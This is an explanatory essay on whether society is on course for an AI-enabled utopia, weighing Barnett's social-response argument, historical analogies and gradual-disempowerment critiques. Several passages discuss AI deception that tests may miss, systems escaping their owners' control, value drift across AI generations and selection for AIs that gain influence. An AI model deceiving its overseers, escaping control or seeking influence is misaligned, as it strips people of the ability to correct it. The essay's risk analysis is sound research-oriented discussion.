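# Is society already on a good trajectory toward an AI-enabled utopia? The evidence for and against

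## What the claim says and what would make it true

The trajectory claim is the view that society is already on course for a very good future with artificial intelligence (AI). People who hold it usually accept that not everything is fine today, but they expect regulators, courts, voters, researchers and companies to notice most of the problems that AI causes and deal with them. The claim counts these repairs as part of the present course. *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* (Skoglund and elteerkers, 2023) traces this use of "trajectory" to the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, where it means a rough summary of how the world develops over time, covering how rich and happy people are, what technologies they have, and the state of their science and culture.

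People take three views of the claim. Some accept it because governments now pay attention to AI, institutions tend to correct themselves, and the technology could bring abundance. (The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, lists curing all diseases and interstellar travel among the challenges that AI will let people take on.) Others think society is on the wrong track. They say that AI companies shape the rules meant to bind them, that companies and states are racing one another, and that society is preparing too little for much more capable systems. A third group thinks society could avoid every disaster and still miss most of the value the future might have held. Someone can hold this third view and still be optimistic about regulation, racing and preparation.

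By late 2026 the systems in dispute do much more than answer questions. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes models that write and debug software and carry out long research projects. It also describes a preview feature that lets a developer set a team of AI agents (programs that take their own steps toward a goal) to work with a single instruction. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up for software developers, gives Anthropic's own figures for its new Claude Fable 5.2: 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Anthropic restricts a version with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards mainly to organisations it has verified. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve major models from Google,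 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year. These counts don't measure how fast capability is growing.

### Three parts that can fail separately

The trajectory claim is true only if humanity avoids catastrophe and keeps control of its AI systems, the gains from AI reach people generally, and society stays able to notice and correct its mistakes.

Each part can fail while the others hold. Even if AI systems stay obedient and nobody uses one to start a pandemic, a few firms and their shareholders could take nearly all the new income while most people lose their wages. Sharing would then have failed, though voters could still fix it. Or everyone could have a generous income and excellent medicine under a government that has used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, so that its mistakes persist. This is usually called lock-in, which means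 that institutions, values or a distribution of power become fixed in a form that is very hard to reverse.

Avoiding catastrophe requires preventing people from misusing AI systems, as well as preventing the systems from acting against their owners. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, argues that the basic issue is how much power a system gives its user or itself. A dictator or a doomsday cult could do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient system.

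Nielsen also quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann said no one could find an automatically safe channel for technological progress. The only safeguard von Neumann could see was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". If he was right, the ability to correct mistakes matters more than any single policy, because no policy chosen now will stay right for long. That ability has a limit, since a mistake that causes extinction can't be corrected.

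Splitting the claim also helps avoid the common mistake of concluding that the whole is likely because each part is. Someone who gives each of the three parts an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The parts probably aren't independent, because a society that is good at correcting its mistakes will also be better at avoiding catastrophe. This raises the probability of the whole claim, though never above 80%.

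### Two senses of utopia

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516, and writers have since applied it to almost any ideal society. Most people who accept the trajectory claim seem to have in mind a common-sense utopia, a future of material abundance, good health, freedom and peace for people generally. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a detailed version in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. In this future, people settle disputes by bargaining instead of war, the natural environment has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

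A near-best future, or eutopia, is one that achieves most of the value within humanity's reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a future as near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the value of a "best feasible" future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

A future can meet the lower standard without meeting the higher one. Suppose the common-sense utopia arrives and its economy runs on a trillion digital beings, which are AI systems that have experiences but that the law treats as software. They don't suffer, so nobody complains, but their lives are much worse than they could have been. If there are 100 billion humans with a welfare of 10 each, and each digital being has a welfare of 1 but could have had 10 with better treatment, total welfare is 2 trillion units out of a possible 11 trillion, or about 18%.

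The numbers are invented, but Moorhouse and MacAskill do raise this worry. It depends on three assumptions: that digital beings can have welfare, that their welfare counts as much as a human's, and that welfare adds up across individuals. If any of these is false, the shortfall may shrink or vanish. A world at 18% would also not be bleak. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be vastly better than the world today, and that all the joy in it would be real.

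Moorhouse and MacAskill define such percentages through gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than having that other future for certain. Few people would risk a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy lives on a coin toss. On this definition, someone who still refuses after careful thought should conclude that the common-sense utopia has at least half the value of eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view, on which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, isn't intuitively obvious. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a temporary state from which society can guide itself toward a near-best future.

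### Three readings of "on track"

Someone who says that society is on track with AI may mean that safeguards are adequate now (the level reading), that they are improving (the direction reading), or that they are improving fast enough to keep up with AI (the pace reading). People often offer evidence for one reading as if it supported another. For instance, when a government founds a testing institute, that is good evidence that safeguards are improving but very little evidence that they are improving fast enough.

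The direction reading can hold while the pace reading fails. Suppose AI systems without safeguards would cause 1,000 serious incidents this year, and that number doubles every year. Safeguards stop 90% of the incidents this year, and the share they miss shrinks by a fifth each year.

| Year | Incidents without safeguards | Share that safeguards stop | Incidents that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
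| 2 | 2,000 | 92% | 160 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 93.6% | 256 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 94.9% | 410 |

Safeguards improve every year, but the number of incidents still grows by 60% a year (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). To hold that number steady, the share slipping through would have to halve each year, which means safeguards would have to stop 98.75% by year 4. Suppose also that society can absorb 200 incidents a year. Then the level reading is true in years 1 and 2 and false from year 3 on. An official who checked in year 2 would have found an adequate level and a rising success rate, and would have badly misjudged the trajectory.

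The trajectory claim is about where society is heading, so it depends on how quickly safeguards are improving. It could be true even if safeguards are inadequate today, as long as they are catching up.

A defender of the claim can reasonably object that the example fixes the rate of improvement in advance. Real societies improve faster after being harmed, and 256 incidents might shock a legislature into doing what 100 did not. This may well be right, provided the harm is survivable. It also requires a quick response, which there is some reason to doubt. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass while the technology kept advancing. In the invented example, the danger grows eightfold in three years. Von Neumann asked in 1955 whether people could make the necessary adjustments in time, and his most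 hopeful answer was that the species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

### Complacent and conditional optimism

The economist Paul Romer, in *Conditional Optimism*, distinguishes complacent optimism from conditional optimism. A child waiting for presents feels the first kind, while a child planning a treehouse feels the second, knowing that it will take wood, nails and some friends who agree to help.

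Romer had climate change and natural resources in mind. Over two centuries, people increased the yearly extraction of resources a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Although this progress seemed effortless, Romer argues that it depended on what people did in response to incentives, often small ones. Policy therefore matters more than the traditional theory of growth suggested, and bad policy can steer invention toward harm. In a Marketplace interview, *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees economy huge innovation machine* (2018), he gave the example of fracking, a run of discoveries that made oil and gas cheaper to extract, when the same effort could have gone into solar power.

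The argument that AI will turn out well because earlier technologies did depends on why they did. If they turned out well because people worked at it, the record supports optimism about AI, provided people do comparable work again.

Conditional optimists can disagree about whether governments and companies will do the necessary work. Suppose two of them agree that a very good outcome has a 90% chance if the work is done and a 20% chance if it isn't. One thinks the work is 80% likely to happen, which makes the overall chance 76% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). The other thinks it is 30% likely, which makes the overall chance 41%. They agree about the technology and about what good policy would achieve, but they disagree about politics, and only the first has much reason to accept the trajectory claim. A complacent optimist would give nearly the same high figure whether or not anyone did the work.

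Nielsen's essay draws a related distinction between wise and foolish optimism. A wise optimist fully accepts the risks and then works to overcome them. A foolish one is like a patient who learns they have cancer, decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as before. Unlike Romer's distinction, which is about effort, Nielsen's is about diagnosis, so a person may work very hard for a good future and still be a foolish optimist because they deny the danger that most threatens it. The cancer analogy doesn't establish that the existential risk is real, and Nielsen makes the charge of foolishness conditional on that.

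### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) points out that predictions about human affairs can affect what happens, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. His example is an imaginary bank, solvent in 1932, that collapses because enough depositors hear it is about to collapse and withdraw their money. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) explains that someone forms a belief and acts on it, and the action makes the belief true or, in the suicidal case, false.

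Forecasts about AI can go wrong in this second way whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. If ministers and executives believe that everything is on track, they may cut the testing budget, postpone the bill and move their best people elsewhere, which would make the belief false. If they believe that disaster is coming, they may prevent it. Nielsen observes that any sufficiently strong argument for existential risk will probably lead people to avert the risk. The person who gave the warning then looks like an alarmist, even if the warning is the reason the disaster didn't happen.

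Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Merton mentions two nations that believe war is inevitable and arm against each other until it breaks out. Romer thinks pessimism leads to denial, procrastination and apathy. He may be right, but he gives no measurements.

A forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces a probability of disaster p, and people's reaction makes the true probability 0.5 − 0.4p. If the forecaster announces 5%, people relax and the true figure is 48%. If the forecaster announces 90%, people mobilise and it is 14%. If the forecaster announces 36%, the true figure is also 36%. A commenter on the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that at least one such stable number must exist if the reaction varies smoothly with the forecast, but need not exist if the reaction jumps. For example,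 if governments do nothing at any forecast up to 30%, leaving the risk at 50%, and mobilise fully above that, reducing it to 10%, every possible forecast is wrong. The commenter thinks such jumps are unusual, but a legislature may produce one, since it either passes a bill or doesn't.

The post notes that many forecasts have no such effect, because people know the forecast already includes their efforts. The footballer Mohamed Salah, for example, keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win. The trajectory claim is a forecast of this sort, since it counts on future corrections, so it is safe to publish only among people who will keep working on those corrections after reading it. Where people might not, the post recommends conditional forecasts, which give one probability of disaster if governments add no safeguards and another if they add specified ones. People can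 then react to the forecast without making either number false. The post suggests that such forecasts would also clear up part of the disagreement about AI risk, because some forecasters assume heavy investment in safety or strict regulation without saying so, and others assume neither.

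## The case that society is on track

Optimists give two arguments that society is on track for an AI-enabled utopia. The first is that people respond to threats they can see, and they will see plenty from AI before it can do irreparable harm. The second is that AI could make people far richer and healthier, and the institutions that coped with electricity and the internet can cope with AI. Optimists need both arguments, because a society that only avoided disaster would be no better off than it is today.

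### Barnett's argument from visible danger

On 1 November 2023, two days after US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett posted *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. Barnett thought that stories about AI catastrophe usually assume an "inattentive humanity", which notices the danger too late or does little about it. His case against that assumption runs roughly as follows:

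1. AI becomes more capable gradually and noticeably, over years.
2. Researchers therefore have time to study each generation of models and show other people how they fail.
3. People care about not being killed by AI. They also think ahead, and they often listen to well-informed experts.
4. Governments will therefore regulate AI, and they will tighten the rules as evidence of danger builds up.

He concluded that society will give AI something close to the attention and diligence it deserves.

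Barnett mostly cited events from 2023. Besides Biden's order, these included a British summit on AI safety, a statement by leading scientists that AI might cause extinction, a hearing in Congress and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy, so people will presumably react more strongly as it becomes more powerful.

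Barnett told commenters that his claim was about how well society responds at any given time, given what AI can do and what people know about it by then, not that the rules of 2023 were sufficient. Weak rules in 2023 therefore don't count against his claim, but a failure to tighten them as AI improved would. The record since then is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but several legislatures have passed AI laws.

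The case depends heavily on its first premise. In 2011 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself and then improves too quickly for outsiders to react. Barnett thought this scenario had become very unlikely because large companies were building AI in full view. Some commenters objected that the basement was mainly meant to show how few insights AI might require, not how few people would work on it. One still thought the final leap to superhuman AI would most likely take months.

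AI could also arrive gradually for a decade and then speed up. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview on the blog Windows on Theory, describes capabilities as still growing exponentially, perhaps at a faster rate recently as developers start to use AI to build AI. If the rate has risen, the experience of 2023 is a weaker guide to how much time governments will have later.

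### Two forerunners

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had already asked the question Barnett was answering: *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He laid out an "argument for hope" and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument holds that visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, because performance in vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly. Elites who see those signals will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. Selfish people have more reason to act on AI than on climate change, since an AI disaster would hurt them too. The last premise is that things will turn out fine if elites take safety measures.

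Muehlhauser didn't accept the argument. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would come. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not". Ten years later, Barnett had good evidence for the first two steps of the argument for hope, but much less for the last one.

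In 2016 Stefan Schubert called the pessimists' supposed mistake "sleepwalk bias". In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he argued that people who predict the future often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. Marx, for example, didn't expect the ruling classes to do what was needed to prevent a revolution. Schubert suggested two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and forecasters often confuse a prediction (what will happen) with a warning (what will happen unless someone acts).

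Schubert treated this as one reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk, which stronger reasons on the other side could outweigh. He later listed five conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast.
- It is hard to see whether it is coming.
- Voters care more about immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

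AI could plausibly meet all five conditions, and Schubert himself named human-level AI as a possible example of the second. So someone can believe in sleepwalk bias and still expect people to sleepwalk with AI.

It is also unclear whether the bias exists. One commenter listed disasters that people had time to prevent but didn't, including the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Another said that only a representative sample of past warnings could settle the matter, and that it would be hard to collect.

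### Ozone, Covid and nuclear weapons

The ozone layer is probably the optimists' best example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. They first committed to halving CFC production and later to ending it. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty. In 2022 UN-backed scientists expected most of the ozone layer to recover by about 2040.

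The Montreal Protocol followed almost exactly the process in Barnett's fourth premise, in which rules start out modest and become stricter as evidence accumulates. Governments signed it before scientists had fully established what was causing the ozone hole. But the problem was unusually easy to solve. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes, and consumers didn't have to give up their refrigerators. The treaty also came thirteen years after the first warning, and AI could change greatly during a similar delay, since the most impressive systems thirteen years ago were learning to label photographs.

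Covid is a harder test, because the danger grew within weeks. In 2020 Sammy Martin tried to draw a general lesson from it in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starting with predictions that had gone wrong. On 1 March Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to the forum, had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public wouldn't obey a strict lockdown well enough. Instead, many governments acted late but forcefully, and people mostly complied. European lockdowns brought R, the average number of people each infected person infects, down from 3 or 4 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

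Where governments did less, as in the United States, R stayed close to 1. Martin thought this was too neat to be a coincidence. He argued that people behaved like a thermostat, staying at home out of fear when cases rose and going out again when they fell. He called this tendency *Morituri Nolumus Mori*, or "we who are about to die don't want to".

The rest of the pandemic mostly supported Martin's view. The World Health Organization later estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. That is a small fraction of what Wei Dai feared, but the forecasters Martin cited had expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Vaccines arrived within a year, and in *The Era of Global Risk*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2023) credits science with rescuing the world.

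Martin acknowledged that governments had planned as badly as he expected, and that a late, forceful response is enough only for some dangers. A lockdown that reduces R from 3 to 0.7 cuts transmission by about 77%. With a virus that starts at an R of 8, the same cut leaves R at about 1.9, so new infections nearly double in each round. In the AI version Martin imagines, warning signs grow over a couple of years while most people ignore them. Then everyone panics, and governments ban further development right before the crisis, or possibly too late.

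He also quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks self-interest alone should make countries spend heavily on survival. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about $30 trillion to 300 million Americans. This is a good reason to expect governments to care once they believe in the danger. But as one commenter pointed out, Covid was a special case, because staying at home protected the person who did it. A company that trains its models more slowly bears the whole loss itself, while everyone shares the added safety.

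The record on nuclear weapons is more impressive but harder to interpret. Governments have used only two in war, both in August 1945, though they have owned thousands since the 1950s. There have been many near misses. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles and judged it a false alarm. Martin takes the near misses as a sign that people have a strong tendency to stop disasters at the last moment.

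The nuclear near misses of the Cold War were probably less deadly than they look, according to the researcher Anders Sandberg, whom Martin quotes. He is answering the objection that perhaps humanity was just lucky, and nobody is around to discuss the histories that ended badly. If near misses usually led to extinction when there were many warheads, survivors should find few near misses in their records from those years. The records show roughly the opposite, with many near misses at the height of the Cold War.

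Eighty years without a nuclear war doesn't show that the risk is small. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through that period, so the record is barely evidence against that figure. It is stronger evidence against 5% a year, which would leave less than a 2% chance. Yet even 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. Petrov was also one man using his own judgement, and it was luck that he was on duty that night, so his decision is weak evidence that institutions correct themselves.

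### Whether the response would have come anyway

Many readers of Barnett's post thought he had drawn the wrong lesson. One wrote that the policies of 2023 "did not 'just happen'", because people worried about AI risk had put a huge amount of work into them. If so, the policies are evidence that such effort can succeed, but little evidence of what society does without it.

Barnett had argued in the post that the timing suggested the main cause was the impressive new language models, more than any special push by activists. A commenter suggested checking this against China, where worries about existential risk had less influence but the government had still regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The European Union had also drafted its AI Act before such worries became widespread. But the commenter also thought that people concerned about catastrophe had influenced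 key parts of Biden's order, and that China's testing standard didn't focus on catastrophic risks.

Barnett seems right that governments regulate a powerful new technology without much prompting. But the rules aimed at catastrophe seem to owe a good deal to the people who campaigned for them. His argument depends on those rules in particular, since a law on deepfakes does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its owners' control.

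Barnett agreed that nobody should be complacent. He wanted people to shift their effort to the problems society was least likely to solve by itself, and he saw little value in predicting what would happen if activists did nothing, because they obviously would do something. His reply is also a fair defense of the claim that society is on a good trajectory, since that claim already includes future corrections. But it makes the claim a form of Romer's conditional optimism.

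### If alignment is hard

A strong reaction can still fail if nobody knows what to do. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, may be so hard that no ordinary amount of regulation would be enough. Barnett considered this possibility and saw no strong evidence for it. If AI deception turned out to be very hard to catch, he expected researchers to demonstrate the problem with small models they had trained to deceive, and regulators to adapt. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules with sensible tests for deception before 2035, and opened a prediction market on the question.

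Some commenters doubted that governments could get the details right. One had been pleasantly surprised by the general direction of policy, but thought that researchers lacked the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds of deception. A law can't require tests for such deception until someone has invented them. Another commenter wanted the kind of understanding that engineers usually have before they start a high-risk project, and said that without it, little short of a complete halt would be reassuring. Barnett acknowledged that his disagreement with people who want a pause was often more about how hard alignment is than about how society will respond.

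Even a clumsy reaction may be enough if alignment is easy, but a last-minute ban may not help for long if it is very hard. A commenter on Martin's essay argued that by the time people panic, AI may be only a step or two of scaling away from superhuman ability, and researchers could get there with more efficient algorithms despite a ban on larger training runs. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that leaders in a crisis tend to adopt whatever proposals are already available from prestigious sources, so people who prepare good ones now could have a lot of influence later.

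The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how hard alignment is. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, and that they follow their developers' written specifications more closely. But it also finds the improvement too small to match the higher stakes. This supports the direction reading of "on track" and counts against the pace reading. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series on the state of AI safety, rejects the view that doom is now likely and out of the field's control, though its author has become more pessimistic since 2024.

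### Barnett's later views, and his exception

Barnett still expects society to respond strongly, but he seems to have become more worried that it will overreact. His 2023 post already warned about badly written rules, citing a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who weren't infringing copyright. Some critics blame that law for discouraging cryptography research. In a later comment in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he can hardly name a technology that society clearly underregulates today, and he expects more pressure for AI rules to overshoot.

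This is a problem for the trajectory claim because a society that regulates AI too heavily may be safe, but it will also get fewer new medicines and less growth, the benefits expected in the second optimistic argument. Barnett's later view therefore lends some support to the first argument but somewhat weakens the second.

He has also argued that the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth is extremely unlikely in the next several decades. Barnett includes AIs in "intelligent life", so this isn't a prediction that humans will survive. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he and the researcher Ege Erdil have questioned treating utopia and extinction as the only two outcomes. They later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and with a third founder they wrote a rebuttal of the case that AI is on course to cause extinction. Barnett now has a financial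 interest in the question, although he seems to have held similar views before founding the company.

Even in 2023 Barnett made an exception for long-term value drift, which he didn't expect society to solve by default. Value drift here means a gradual change in the values of AI systems over many generations, until they no longer resemble anything that people today would endorse. Suppose each generation of AI helps to design the next and passes on 98% of its values. The difference between one generation and the next would be only 2%, which might not seem urgent, but after fifty generations only about 36% of the original values would remain.

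Barnett was also sympathetic to AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will act on AI systems like natural selection, favouring those that are best at spreading and gaining influence. Neither process has to produce an event that would alarm legislators. When a commenter doubted that anyone could make progress on value drift, Barnett replied that the hard parts of AI risk may well be those that people barely notice, because there is strong reason to expect hidden problems to go unsolved. His post's reasoning implies that a society that responds to visible dangers will tend to miss hidden ones.

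### The promise of abundance

The second argument starts from what the technology could do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thought they could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years by running the whole research process, from designing experiments to inventing new measurement methods. He expected progress to be ten times faster rather than a thousand times faster because cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run.

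By the end of that period, Amodei thought, medicine might prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers. He was less confident about poverty, and even less confident about peace and democracy, because he saw no built-in reason for AI to favour them. The essay describes what could happen if everything went well, so it is only limited evidence that society is already heading there.

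Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closer to making that claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that the takeoff had already begun and would feel manageable to people living through it, because they soon take each advance for granted. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford. But he wrote that developers have to solve alignment before they make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

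Both men were praising a product they sell. The bloggers Rudolf and Florence, who had no such product to sell, explain the economic mechanism more fully in their essay on the benefits of AI. For the past few centuries, more people meant more ideas, which brought more wealth and food, which supported more people. That loop is now breaking because richer societies no longer have more children, and the world's population will probably be shrinking by the end of this century. AI could replace the old loop with one in which wealth pays for energy, energy runs more AI systems, and those systems produce the ideas that create more wealth.

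Rudolf and Florence compare 142 countries to show that wealth is worth having. Average life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person and 0.74 with the logarithm of energy use. These correlations are strong, but they don't prove that money causes the satisfaction. No country is yet rich enough to show what happens at ten times today's highest incomes.

The logarithmic scale also means that each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in satisfaction. If the relationship is causal and holds for individuals, an extra $1,000 raises satisfaction about 35 times as much for someone who earns $1,000 a year as for someone who earns $50,000. Abundance would then do much less good if most of the new income went to people who are already rich than if it went to the poor.

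The long-run record supports the optimists. Rudolf and Florence call the industrial revolution arguably the best thing that ever happened, because measures of human well-being that had been flat or erratic for centuries rose sharply after it. Rees says at the start of a book about global catastrophes that most people in most nations have never had a better time to be alive, so he evidently thinks a good record is compatible with serious danger ahead.

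Amodei has since written much darker essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned that the coming years would be "impossibly hard", though he still believed that humanity could win. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that his main proposal, transparency laws, seems far too small for the civilisational catastrophe he describes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he goes further and calls for mandatory outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. None of this withdraws his account of the benefits, but he clearly doesn't think they will arrive regardless of what people do. Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) stayed closer to the earlier optimism and argued for building computing capacity much faster, so that society wouldn't have to choose between curing cancer and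 tutoring every child.

### Slow change and ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject utopian predictions about AI, but they argue that institutions can absorb it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first. Factory owners, for instance, took about forty years to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

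Slow adoption gives courts, regulators and professions time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They also want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse rather than take drastic measures based on speculative dangers.

The comparison with electricity could fail because AI, unlike a dynamo, could help companies adopt it. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this could shorten the gap between inventing human-level AI and using it widely. A company that buys computers has to hire technicians and security experts, but an AI that could do those jobs could install itself, connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. The essay also treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect a longer gap. For example, a hospital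 can't legally replace its doctors overnight, however good the software is.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes humans. Later in 2025, its authors and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement agreeing that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether such systems are coming soon.

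Amodei and Altman expect enormous gains soon, which would require institutions to adapt faster than they ever have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to cope because the gains will arrive slowly. An optimist about abundance therefore can't simply combine the first pair's forecast with the second pair's confidence in institutions.

Abundance could still come more slowly. If AI helped keep incomes growing by 3% a year, people would be more than four times as rich in fifty years, and institutions would have two generations to adjust. Or medicine might advance quickly while most other industries changed slowly. Neither future is as dramatic as Amodei's, but either might lead to something like the common-sense utopia if people shared the gains.

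Rudolf and Florence doubt that sharing will happen by itself. They think people were lucky that industrial states needed a large, educated and prosperous middle class to be powerful, which gave those states a reason to look after it. A state whose AI systems do most of the work may not need its citizens in the same way.

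## The case that society is on the wrong track

Critics of the trajectory claim start from Rudolf and Florence's closing idea that states and companies treat people well partly because they need them. They argue that people who want to avoid an AI disaster may still repeatedly have good reasons to do things that make one more likely. Critics can therefore accept Barnett's premise that people badly want to avoid such a disaster, and they don't have to believe that anyone in charge is stupid or wicked.

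### How competition, money and weak rules feed each other

Suppose a company has nearly finished a powerful new model, and its engineers want three more months to test it. If a rival is about to release something similar, the company will lose customers, investors and staff by waiting, and the public will face a poorly tested model anyway. So the company goes ahead. A government that fears falling behind another country will hesitate to slow its own companies down for much the same reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes similar pressure on firms that merely use AI, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that doesn't.

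The most successful AI companies have a lot of money and a lot to lose from strict rules, so they have a strong incentive to spend some of that money on lobbyists, political campaigns and swaying public opinion. If this works, softer rules bring in more money, which buys more influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which tried to influence both governments and the public for decades.

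Weak rules then leave companies to do most of the preparing. Each decides for itself how much testing is enough while racing the others. Anthropic, for example, helped pioneer responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to halt development if tests find dangerous capabilities. According to *Have we already lost?*, most rivals adopted looser versions, many of which don't mention withdrawing a model, and Anthropic has since loosened its own. A promise like this puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals are close behind. If companies test less and release sooner, their rivals have to hurry too.

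All this could be true without the situation spiralling out of control. Suppose each extra unit of competitive pressure creates *g* further units through its effects on money and rules. The total from one initial unit is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. When *g* is 0.5, the initial pressure doubles and then levels off. When *g* is 0.9, it grows tenfold before levelling off, and when *g* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Evidence that each trend strengthens the next shows that *g* is above zero, but not that it is as high as 1.

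Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse, and leave out that people also resist, organise and change their minds. If public anger lowered *g* from 0.9 to 0.5, the total would fall from ten units to two.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture might keep each other in check. They answer that the influence these systems have on each other can do harm as easily as good. For example, a state can regulate an industry, but the industry can also lobby the state. This is a good reason not to take the checks for granted, though it doesn't show that they will fail.

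### Gradual disempowerment

The main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, because it would apply even if nobody lobbied and every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. It has five steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them (by voting or choosing what to buy, for instance) and partly because they can't run without people.
2. AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
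3. Competition will push firms and states to use the substitute, and those that refuse will fall behind.
4. As firms and states come to need people less, people will lose influence over them.
5. The losses will spread, because people who have lost their economic power will find it harder to defend their political power, and the other way round.

In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they cannot regain that ability. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

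Every society so far has depended on its people, so people rarely notice how much that dependence matters. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government also needs people to pay taxes and carry out its orders. It can't push them too far, because soldiers and police may refuse orders and everyone else may revolt. Automated forces and AI surveillance would reduce both risks.

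The milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, could easily be mistaken for success. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy that grows by 10% a year, while their own income grows by 3%. After fifty years they are much richer, but they receive only about 4% of the total. The rest goes to the AI-run part of the economy. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford basic necessities.

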